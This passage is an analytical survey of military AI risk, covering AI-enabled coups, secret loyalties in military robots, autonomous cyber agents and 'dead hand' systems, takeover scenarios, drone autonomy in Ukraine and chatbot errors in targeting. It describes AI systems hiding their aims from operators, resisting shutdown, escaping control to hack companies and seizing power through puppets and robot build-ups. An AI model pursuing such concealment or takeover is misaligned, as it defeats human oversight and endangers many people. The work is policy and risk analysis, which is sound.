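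*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways AI could reduce the number of people needed for a coup. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Someone at an AI company could give a system a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. A small group could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

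A robot with a secret loyalty would be much like a misaligned one to the army that bought it, because both would have reason to hide their aims from their operators. Inspections that could detect hidden aims would therefore make either kind of takeover harder. Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying from several independent suppliers, which should reduce both risks because one corrupted or faulty model would then control only part of the force.

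History supports the claim that soldiers' refusals sometimes stop coups, but the rest of the argument is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues discuss AI that is more broadly capable than people, and they assume that leaders would let it replace much of the army or police. In WBUR's report, Amodei raises the same worry about a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide "who to target, who to shoot at". Replacing only some of the soldiers might be enough, because plotters often need to hold only a capital city for a few days while other units wait to see who wins. A few obedient drone units might manage that.

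One possible safeguard is to build military AI that refuses to take part in a coup. If all the copies ran the same software, they might all refuse, which human soldiers have rarely done. But Aguirre noticed that a weapon able to disobey might also refuse a proper order, while making it always obey removes an old barrier to atrocities. People who mainly fear coups will want weapons that can refuse, whereas those more worried about misaligned AI will tend to want obedience.

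A partial solution would be for the machine to refuse orders only passively. It would stop and report the order, but never fight the person who gave it or resist being switched off. It would still have to recognise a coup, though, and plotters usually present themselves as the lawful government dealing with an emergency.

### Agents that attack through networks

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think the debate about armed robots focuses on the wrong technology. A drone or gun that escapes control eventually runs out of supplies, so they liken a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. They are more worried about military cyber agents, AI systems that plan and carry out hacking operations on their own. Such an agent could copy itself and go on attacking without resupply. This comparison covers how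 much harm each could do after escaping control, but not how likely each is to escape.

Their technical case uses the "kill chain", which divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's aim. They found AI tools that could already do much of the work in the first six stages. The tools were weakest at the last stage, because it requires the system to decide for itself what to do inside an unfamiliar network.

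Dubber and Lazar sketch how a complete agent might work, with one planning program directing others that search for information, write code and compose deceptive emails. In their example, a government tells the agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network and learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its voter rolls a week before the vote. It erases the voter roll files and their backups the day before printing.

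In 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents have since escaped control inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. Those agents were not military, but doubts that software could run such an operation by itself now look out of date.

Governments have two reasons to build cyber agents that can attack electricity, fuel and water supplies. One is to coerce a rival by threatening these services. The other is to have what Dubber and Lazar call a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates by itself if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect this second use to appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons, and they think both motives push governments to deploy agents before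 testing them fully.

A "dead hand" system is especially troubling because it has to work when no commander is left to direct it. Its owners would want it to be hard to switch off, since an enemy might otherwise disable it. They would then have little ability to stop it if it started by mistake.

The larger danger depends on an escaped agent finding enough computers to run on and surviving attempts to remove it. Capable models need powerful hardware, which defenders could search for, although an agent might hide in a data centre whose owner hadn't noticed it. Wrecking a power grid wouldn't put an agent in charge of a country, so the result could be a disaster and a loss of control in the strict sense without being a takeover. The two dangers could still combine, because an agent that was good enough at hacking might gain access to weapons that no army had meant to give it.

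### Smaller wars

Most people who fear a military AI race have the United States and China in mind. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether other wars could matter too, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars against armed groups. They cite 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

They suggest three ways such wars could lead to a loss of control. A government under pressure may deploy AI before it is safe. If a long war has weakened the state and left too few people for intelligence and command work, AI may take over that work, which would give a misaligned system more information and power. Fighting may also make it harder to notice that a system is misbehaving, to tell whether the system or an enemy caused the harm, and to step in.

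Kempkey and colleagues call this their most speculative hypothesis, and don't put numbers on it because that would imply more precision than the evidence allows. They also explain how each effect could be weaker or even reversed. Commanders may prefer weapons that work reliably, AI may assist officials instead of replacing them, and better monitoring may make failures easier to see. All three routes require smaller states or armed groups to obtain AI capable enough to be hard to control.

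Kempkey and colleagues report that cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. But they attribute the spread of drones so far to human skill, not AI, so it is weak evidence that dangerous AI would spread in the same way.

They find stronger support for an indirect route, in which a small war draws in great powers. Their model multiplies the rate of small wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that the fighting then escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. They give no values, but modest changes in several of these factors could compound. If AI doubled both the chance of great powers joining and the chance of escalation, the risk would quadruple. A war between great powers would also give each side a strong reason to put AI in charge of weapons before fully testing it.

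## The view that an armed takeover is unlikely or a distraction

People reject the argument about arming general-purpose AI for conflicting reasons. Some think armed force is too hard for an AI system to seize. Others think a capable enough system could take over without using anyone's weapons, so keeping weapons away from it would achieve little. Others think takeover is the wrong thing to worry about, either because autonomous weapons already kill people or because the case against such weapons is weak.

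### Why force might be hard to seize

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who works at the research group GovAI, set out the case for this view in October 2026. The essay takes that year's escapes by AI agents seriously but disputes the sequence many AI safety researchers expect to follow, in which agents come to run an AI company, governments and armies come to depend on the company's systems, and the agents seize power by force. For that to happen, an AI system would have to want power, it would have to be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. Steckler grants for the sake of argument that an AI system would want power, but doubts the other two conditions.

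Skeptics mainly doubt that armed forces will hand enough control to AI systems. The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is locked up, operated by people and not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler judges that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. An AI system could seize such a force only after the military had replaced much of its equipment with machines that don't yet exist.

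Armies replace equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command until 2019. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) sorts the causes of delay into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, fitting new systems into units, and human oversight. Small drones, for instance, can't carry the computing power the best models need. In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat.

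Steckler also argues that removing the physical obstacles would take long enough for the world to become more alert to the danger. A superintelligent system might overcome any one obstacle, but Steckler thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, similarly argues that AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects against a sudden takeover for now. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last.

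The argument that many barriers would all have to fall is weaker than it looks, because one event could remove many of them at once. Suppose each of the eight barriers has an even chance of falling. If they are independent, all eight fall about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a major war, and each barrier has a 90% chance of falling with a war and about a 46% chance without one. Each barrier still has an even chance overall, but all eight now fall about 4.5% of the time, more than ten times as often. These numbers are invented, but Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of the barriers. Some industrial and technical barriers would remain.

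Steckler nonetheless argues that poorly controlled AI, especially in armed forces, already poses large threats "well short of a full-blown takeover". The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship is a good example. Steckler wants advocates to concentrate on these threats because officials who would dismiss a takeover story might listen, and because many of the same remedies would reduce both dangers.

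The remedies only partly overlap, though. Requiring a person with independent information to approve each attack would help against both mistakes and a hidden aim. Making a targeting model more accurate would reduce mistakes but wouldn't remove a hidden aim, and it might encourage officers to stop checking.

### What an armed force needs from people

Drones depend on people and supplies on the ground. Someone has to charge or fuel each one, fit its warhead and switch it on, and crews load the larger attack drones onto catapults. A drone base also needs power and guards, and trucks have to bring it new drones and spare parts.

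Suppose a misaligned system gains control of a unit with ten catapults and 1,000 one-way attack drones, all fuelled and armed. A representative of an American defence company told Steckler that the catapults in Ukraine reliably break after about 20 launches. At 50 launches a day, the unit could launch about 200 drones over four days before it needed repairs, leaving about 800 on the ground. Even this assumes that crews keep loading the catapults. If they stopped, the unit could launch no more drones, and those already in the air would be gone within hours.

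A bigger stockpile would help only briefly. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, so 100,000 would last about 11 days at that rate. The Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 through its Replicator programme but had delivered only hundreds by then, which would last less than three hours at Ukraine's rate.

Ships carry more supplies, but an unmanned ship has no obvious way to clean or repair its own engine. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that builds unmanned vessels, asked Steckler what happens when a seagull flies into the engine's air intake. On a crewed ship, sailors would clean it out and make repairs.

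Better guidance reduces the number of drones an attack needs. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, about 75,000 of 100,000 drones would get through instead of 15,000. Short supplies also hinder a three-day coup much less than an occupation. Smith (2026), in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, thinks drones still can't hold territory without humans, although armies can now sometimes mount an assault with no people at the front.

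The supply argument has a larger gap. Soldiers deliver fuel because they are ordered to, and most of them never meet whoever issued the order. A system that ran an army's logistics software could send ordinary-looking orders and have people load its catapults. Dependence on people protects against a takeover only if those people discover that something is wrong and can refuse. An AI system that openly attacked its own side would probably lose its supplies quickly, but one that acted through a general, or convincingly impersonated a general, might keep them.

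### If machines did the supply and repair

Robots can't yet do most of this work. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record. But it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane, and a human support crew trailed behind in case something broke.

If robots could load, refuel and repair other machines, most of the supply argument would fail. The research organisation RAND warns that general AI combined with mobile, dexterous robots "could create a systemic vulnerability", since a software update might give an adversary control of millions of them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes the extreme of this development, in which every country relies wholly on an automated military and AI systems could trivially take over the world if they wanted to. Steckler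 could accept that description and still doubt that any country will reach that point soon.

Much of the dispute is therefore about speed. The best reply to Steckler is that armies may have little choice. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Small Wars Journal goes further, arguing that in a war between militaries with human-level general AI, whichever side slows down for human intervention will see its forces shattered, though nobody has fought such a war. Scharre also expects competition to push people out of the loop, but told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the shift would take decades.

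Factories also limit speed. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, pointed out in an interview summarised in InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) that building a bulldozer factory takes bulldozers. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) writes that "You cannot take over the world with tokens" and notes that a chip takes three months to make.

In answer to this, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that superintelligent systems could steer today's best robots as they weld and build, or coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. That would ease the shortage of skilled labour, which causes part of the delay. But cement would still take time to set and ships would still take days to cross the Pacific, so an industrial build-up would probably still take years, and outsiders would see much of it.

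### Whether an AI system would need weapons at all

A different kind of sceptic thinks Steckler is arguing about the wrong route to a takeover. On this view, killer robots would help an AI system, but they wouldn't be necessary if it could hire mercenaries, persuade officials or hack whatever it needed. They also wouldn't be sufficient, because drones can't plan a campaign, govern a country or keep a data centre running.

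The scenarios people now discuss most fit this view fairly well. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, a massive cyberattack on infrastructure and the centralisation of power. Bogosian made the point in 2017, adding nanotechnology and robots built by the system itself, and concluded that securing autonomous weapons against a superintelligence would achieve little. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Nate Soares, who expects misaligned superintelligence to be fatal, suggests that AI agents might enlist humans who trust them, but says "We're not there yet". Yudkowsky and colleagues mention a small precedent, a 2026 incident in which agents tricked people into helping them.

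An AI system that could hire people might still prefer weapons, though, mainly because human helpers, unlike drones, might expose the plan.

Robots also matter for what comes after a takeover. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* separates three outcomes. Without robots, an AI system could kill everyone, and itself, or it could rule over living people, because the people would do the work. To rule a world without humans, it would need machines that could mine, manufacture and repair by themselves.

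The same essay sketches how a system without miraculous technology might take over the world. The system takes power in one country through a human puppet, spends about a year building robots that build more robots, and then attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The middle stage is the most vulnerable. The robot economy would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, chip factories would be the hardest part, and other countries could strike if they discovered the project. One year looks very optimistic for a project of that size, especially if it has to stay secret.

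In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra proposes a test of when AI would no longer need people. AI is self-sufficient if its factories, mines, chip plants and robots could keep running and expanding after a plague killed every human. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra considers such self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years.

Others reply that a few solar panels, some chips and a remote-controlled robot might be enough to start rebuilding. But those parts come from long supply chains and wear out, so the robot would have to replace them before they failed. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, thinks such plans treat the world like a chessboard, where the cleverer player can always find a way to win. In the physical world, someone has to haul enormous amounts of material, and there is a limit to how much a better plan can shorten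 that work. This seems right about extinction by 2030, but it is a much weaker argument against a takeover that leaves people alive and working.

A surviving system would therefore most need robots that can repair power lines, rather than armed ones. Weapons become important again if the system depends on unwilling human workers.

The best reply to the argument that weapons are beside the point is that it assumes a very powerful system. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily, by many different paths. If takeover is harder than that, a system has to weigh an attempt at power against what it would lose by failing. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, continued cooperation at 0.3 and a failed attempt at 0. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is above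 30%. Weapons that raised that chance from 20% to 40% would change its decision, but they would not change the decision of a system that already had a 95% chance.

Bogosian had assumed that nobody could do much about a superintelligence once it reached the internet. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents reached the internet and hacked companies without taking over a country, which suggests that systems of middling power can exist, able to misbehave seriously but lacking an easy path to power.

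Even with automated supply and repair, a system with other routes to power would not need weapons. But weapons would come much closer to being sufficient for a takeover, since a system that seized an automated army would also get the machines that supply and repair it. Those machines might even keep the system itself running if they could maintain power stations and make chips.

### Whether takeover talk hides present killing

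Jacobin's introduction to *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) says that talk about doomsday has obscured the fact that AI already helps to kill people. The magazine then interviews Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Their main example is a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026. It flew towards a petrol station, recognised the propane tanks and tried to crash into them. Sparrow doubted that this made it fully autonomous, because a person had chosen the type of target, the petrol station and the moment of launch. The ability wasn't new. Sparrow mentions an American anti-ship missile that picks the most valuable ship in a group, while later missiles in the same wave pick the next most valuable. The new elements seemed to be that Russia had used such a drone, that it ran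 on a widely available Nvidia chip and that it had killed civilians.

The drone probably counts as autonomous under the ICRC's test, since its sensors matched an object to a stored profile and nobody approved the final choice. Sparrow's hesitation still slightly weakens the headline that killer robots are "already here". If this drone counts as a killer robot, so does the Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s.

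The deaths are real whichever definition one uses. But the claim that talk of takeover draws attention away from them needs evidence that one concern displaces the other, and the magazine's introduction contains none. Aguirre's Future of Life Institute, for example, has campaigned on both. Talk of takeover can also draw attention to existing weapons, because someone who first hears about armed AI through a story about machines seizing power may go on to ask what current systems do.

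The better version of the complaint is that legislators have limited time, and a rule aimed at superintelligence might do nothing for people near a petrol station in Ukraine. Automated logistics wouldn't answer that complaint, because it wouldn't help today's victims. But it would make takeover harder to dismiss as a distraction, because the same machines would then be killing people and removing one of the main obstacles to seizing power.

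### Bogosian's case against opposing autonomous weapons

Bogosian and Sparrow agree that takeover is a poor reason to campaign against autonomous weapons, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Bogosian answers the fear that sparing soldiers will make war more frequent by arguing that total deaths could still fall. If half of those killed in war are civilians, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war, so wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before the total rose. In Bogosian's model of how states weigh the costs of war, wars would become that frequent only if states regarded the extra cost of losing soldiers instead of machines as more than a third of the total cost of war.

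Remote-controlled vehicles also spare soldiers, so banning only autonomous weapons wouldn't remove the temptation to fight. This weakens one argument for a ban, but it doesn't answer the worry about coups, because remote-controlled weapons still need operators who can refuse orders.

Bogosian argues that an autonomous weapon isn't necessarily a worse target for hackers than a power plant or a crewed jet. An attacker who changed the coordinates in a guided bomb could already kill many civilians, yet this rarely happens, because military equipment is hard to reach. Bogosian also expects armed forces to be an excellent place to test AI, because machines that kill will face the strictest safety demands. That is harder to believe since May 2025, when, according to Steckler, the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%.

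Bogosian also replied to Aguirre's 2020 case for concern, arguing that a swarm released from a shipping container would struggle to cover a city because the cheapest drones fly only about 100 metres. Better ones, at 20 km/h, would need half an hour to reach people 10 km away, and most people would be indoors or could get inside. The point about shelter still has some force, but the range figure is out of date, since most of Ukraine's expendable drones now cost under $1,000 and fly much further than 100 metres.

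Their most important disagreement is about nuclear war. Bogosian supposed that automation might prevent a quarter of the 87,000 annual deaths in wars involving states, which would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. Aguirre's essay estimated that a nuclear war between great powers would kill one to seven billion people and had a 0.5% to 20% chance of happening in the next few decades. Bogosian took middle values of four billion deaths and a 10% chance, or 400 million expected deaths. If autonomous weapons raised that chance from 10% to 11%, expected deaths would rise by 40 million.

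Bogosian considered a rise of a tenth too pessimistic but conceded that the risk of nuclear escalation matters much more than some of the direct effects. That concession is important on these middle values, because a rise in the probability from 10% to about 10.02% would cancel all 650,000 lives saved, and nobody can forecast the effect of a new weapon that precisely. On Aguirre's lowest values, the probability would have to rise by about 13% of its original level to cancel them, and Bogosian's case would look much stronger.

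Automating supply and repair would strengthen Bogosian's argument about casualties, because truck drivers and mechanics would be out of danger too. But it would weaken the argument about hacking, because an intruder who took over a weapon would no longer need someone to reload it.

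## Whether general-purpose AI is entering weapons and command

The four views imply different predictions about what armed forces will connect to their weapons, and by late 2026 there was enough evidence to check some of these predictions. Both sides in Ukraine had flown drones that reportedly chose their own targets, but the evidence suggests these drones used narrow image-recognition software. Armed forces had used general-purpose models mainly in headquarters, to help analysts and planners decide what to attack.

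### What drones decide for themselves

A human pilot picks the target for most drones with AI in this war, using the drone's camera feed. The software then keeps the drone pointed at the target for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), this lock-on was still the only use of machine vision at scale in August 2026.

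One Ukrainian interceptor automates much more of the flight. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* reports that it handles 95% of the work of bringing down a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, once an operator has selected the target. The remaining 5% includes choosing what to attack, which matters most in the Pentagon's definition, so the interceptor is further from full autonomy than the 95% figure suggests.

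Both countries have also tested drones that do make this choice. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, described one to the New York Times in July. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Kramer (2026) reported that it picks targets with no radio link to a pilot. Ukraine had used it in test strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

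In an earlier Ukrainian test, around mid-2024, drones near the town of Chasiv Yar reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once switched to "Terminator mode", according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The test became public only in June 2026. Small Wars Journal calls it a one-off and adds that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The strikes in Crimea seem to conflict with those rules, unless tests are exempt.

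Russia seems to be moving in the same direction. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that had an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones used on Kyiv may not have selected their own targets, since a drone can also use autonomous guidance just to navigate without satellites.

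The same caution applies to a claim by Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, that Russian drones that Ukrainian defences knock off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). A drone could do that by recognising a new target, or by following a simple rule to dive when it gets lost. Such a rule would need no AI and would be even less discriminating.

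### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other civilians, both men. Jacobin discussed the case with Robert Sparrow. Accounts of what the drone's AI did come largely from one New York Times article from August 2026, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

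Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it chose its exact target by itself. They had several reasons for thinking so:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Meduza adds that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.
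- Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside, small computers that the chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars.
- The module was not encrypted, so they could see stored images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with the ground below to stay on course.
- They could also examine code that showed which kinds of objects the drone would attack, including propane tanks.

Reporters could check only some of this. Ukrainian officials showed them debris from two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. But, as Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article. The evidence is strong that Russia was flying drones of this kind, but weaker on what this one was doing when it hit the wall. Kramer wrote only that it had "most likely" picked the propane tanks.

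Later versions of the story were less precise. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, wrote that the drone "determined targets on its own", omitting that people had picked the petrol station. The "first" in the title also needs qualifying. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of a *Russian* drone with self-targeting AI killing *civilians*. If the account of the Chasiv Yar test is true, Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers in a similar way two years earlier.

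Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", which describes narrow automation well.

### An image network and a general model

A drone like this can find a target with a small image-recognition network. The camera takes a picture, and the network marks each object it recognises with a box, a label and a confidence score. Ordinary code picks a box whose label is on the target list and measures how far it is from the centre of the picture. The drone steers to reduce that distance, and the cycle repeats many times a second until impact.

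The network outputs only boxes, labels and scores. It can't represent who launched the drone or what the attack is for, and it can't detect propane tanks unless someone has trained it on them.

A *vision-language-action model* turns pictures and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots. An operator could in principle tell such a model to find the truck behind the hangar and stay away from the ambulance, even if nobody had trained it for that order. It would be more flexible than an image network but harder to test, because nobody could list in advance all the instructions it might receive or the ways it might interpret them.

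At least one company has put general-purpose models in charge of armed machines. Wired reported in February 2026 that Scout AI, a Californian start-up, had used one self-driving ground vehicle and two explosive drones to demonstrate its system at a military base. A person typed an order to destroy a blue truck. A language model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) interpreted the order and sent instructions to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicle and the drones. Those models directed simpler software that controlled the machines' movements. The drones searched for the truck, and one flew at it and blew it up.

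This is the clearest example of what the third view predicts, because a general model turned a person's order into a plan and commanded weapons to carry it out. But it was a company's demonstration against one parked truck, with no enemy trying to jam or deceive the system. The published accounts of Russian and Ukrainian drones describe image recognition, not general models.

### Memory, power and response time

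Part of the reason is that large models don't fit on small drones. The memory needed for a model's parameters is their number times the size of each, so 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each, a heavily compressed format, take up 3.5 gigabytes (GB). The table gives rough figures for four sizes of model, assuming 16 bits per parameter for the image network and 4 for the others.

| Model | Memory for parameters | Computer that could hold it | Power |
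|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, 3 million parameters | 0.006 GB | Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer | About 5 watts |
| Small general model, 7 billion | 3.5 GB | Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB | 7 to 25 watts |
| Large language model, 100 billion | 50 GB | One data-centre processor with 80 GB | Up to 700 watts |
| Very large language model, 1 trillion | 500 GB | Eight such processors | About 5,600 watts |

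The hardware in the first row is cheap enough to be disposable. Kryzhanivska reports that the Russian autonomous systems run on boards such as the Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. The hardware in the last row needs too much power for a small electric drone, whose motors may use only a few hundred watts. Some of the largest models run faster by using only a fraction of their parameters for each word, but the computer still has to store all the parameters.

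A small general model (the second row) does fit on a drone, but it is slow. A language model writes its answer in word-pieces, and for each one the computer has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A Jetson Orin Nano can read about 100 GB a second, so a 7-billion-parameter model could write at most about 29 word-pieces a second. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model of that size that researchers released in 2024 to control robot arms, writes seven for every movement. At that rate, the drone would get about four movements a second, and fewer once you include the time the model needs to process each picture.

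A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 7 metres in a quarter of a second. With an image network that handles 30 pictures a second, it would fly less than a metre between corrections. A designer who wanted both flexibility and accuracy would probably let a general model choose the target while simpler software steers, as Scout AI did.

The computers on board weapons cannot run the most capable models, but they can run some smaller general-purpose ones. These are much weaker at planning, so they are less useful to an army and less likely to outwit it. This protection will shrink as chips improve and developers make small models more capable.

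A warship could power a language model for its gun, but the gun would have little time to wait for an answer. Eight data-centre processors and their cooling might draw 10 kilowatts, while the Phalanx gun uses 70 kilowatts when tracking a target. If a model needed 100 tokens to assess an incoming missile and wrote 50 a second, the missile would travel 600 metres before the model finished. The gun has only about seven seconds between its first shot and the missile's impact. The existing program makes the same decision almost at once and doesn't need to understand language. A general model would be more useful earlier, for instance in advising the crew when to switch the gun to automatic mode.

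### What a network link changes

A radio link removes the limits on memory and power, because the model can run in a data centre while the drone carries only a camera and an antenna, but it adds a delay. A signal that goes to a data centre and back through a satellite in high, geostationary orbit travels about 144,000 km, which takes almost half a second. Satellites in low orbit cut this to a few hundredths of a second. Either delay is short enough for choosing a target or changing a route, though half a second is a long time in a final dive.

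Long-range drones already have links that could connect them to a large AI model. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports that Russia has fitted its long-range attack drones with cameras and mesh networks to hit targets in Kyiv more precisely. In a mesh network, each drone relays signals for the others, so the group can stay in contact even when most of them are out of the operator's range. If the network can send images to a human pilot, it can also send them to a large model, though no public evidence suggests that Russia uses one.

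The communications link is also a weak point. In November 2026 Kryzhanivska described speed restrictions on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. The restrictions came from the company's settings, not enemy jamming, and disrupted Ukrainian crews who were trying to intercept Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed.

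Designers therefore have to choose between making a drone hard to jam and connecting it to a large model, and the choice affects the risk of a takeover. The Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas, so Ukraine couldn't jam their control signals, but they also couldn't consult a large model. A drone that takes orders from a large model has to stay connected, and someone can break the connection. A misaligned system in a data centre might be far more capable than any onboard system, but it would lose the use of its weapons whenever the network went down, unless it had already assigned their targets.

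### Language models in headquarters

Headquarters have more electricity, more time and plenty of text to process, and general-purpose models have spread much faster there than in weapons. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) and other reports describe American forces using Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

It is uncertain how much the model did. Kane and Chaudhry's figure of roughly 1,000 AI-assisted targets in the first 24 hours in Iran may be too high. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time, while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. If that is right, people or other systems supplied many of the targets. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 3,000 targets in total were attacked using intelligence that Claude had gathered. That could mean that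 the model proposed each target, or only that it summarised a document in the target's file.

The worst mistake of the campaign shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether AI was at fault. In late February an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed well over 100 people, many of them children. Suspicion fell on AI at first, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said people were at fault. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures: people had missed an analyst's note saying that the building was a school, and the military's computer systems didn't share information.

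That evidence suggests Claude probably did not invent the target, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone checked it. Military Times reports that Central Command had used outdated intelligence, and that officials had not yet answered questions about whether a human had verified the target. A language model given the same outdated file would most likely have made the same error faster.

People may also check less as they get used to the models. Defense One (2026) reports Wharton business school research finding that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results. Some relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". The researchers didn't study officers choosing targets, who have more training and more at stake. But training may not be enough to prevent the problem, since the Patriot crews of 2003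 were trained too.

China wants similar systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for AI to help with command, intelligence and targeting, which the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show what the military hoped to buy, but not what it received or how well it worked.

### The Chinese ship

The fullest public account of a chatbot influencing the use of force is CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Published in September 2026, it reported that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) covers most of what CNN's sources described.

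Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, provided information about the ship's cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

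The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had helped to write it and had got the cargo wrong, and the boarding did not go ahead.

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The chatbot used classified databases, which suggests it was a government system or at least had a government connection, but a former senior official said commercial and government chatbots aren't necessarily very different.

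The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in the standard format, and a chatbot can write in that format whether or not the content is true. An analyst writing the report without a chatbot might have noticed that the evidence was thin.

Ynet's summary attributes the misidentification to the chatbot, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to the analyst. Both descriptions are fair, since the chatbot produced the error and the analyst passed it on. CNN treated the episode as a sign that people acting on false information are a more immediate danger than AI escaping control, which is close to the accident view.

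### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides what a general-purpose model may do in war. Anthropic was already supplying Claude for classified work when, in early 2026, the Pentagon asked to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on the model's use, which covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

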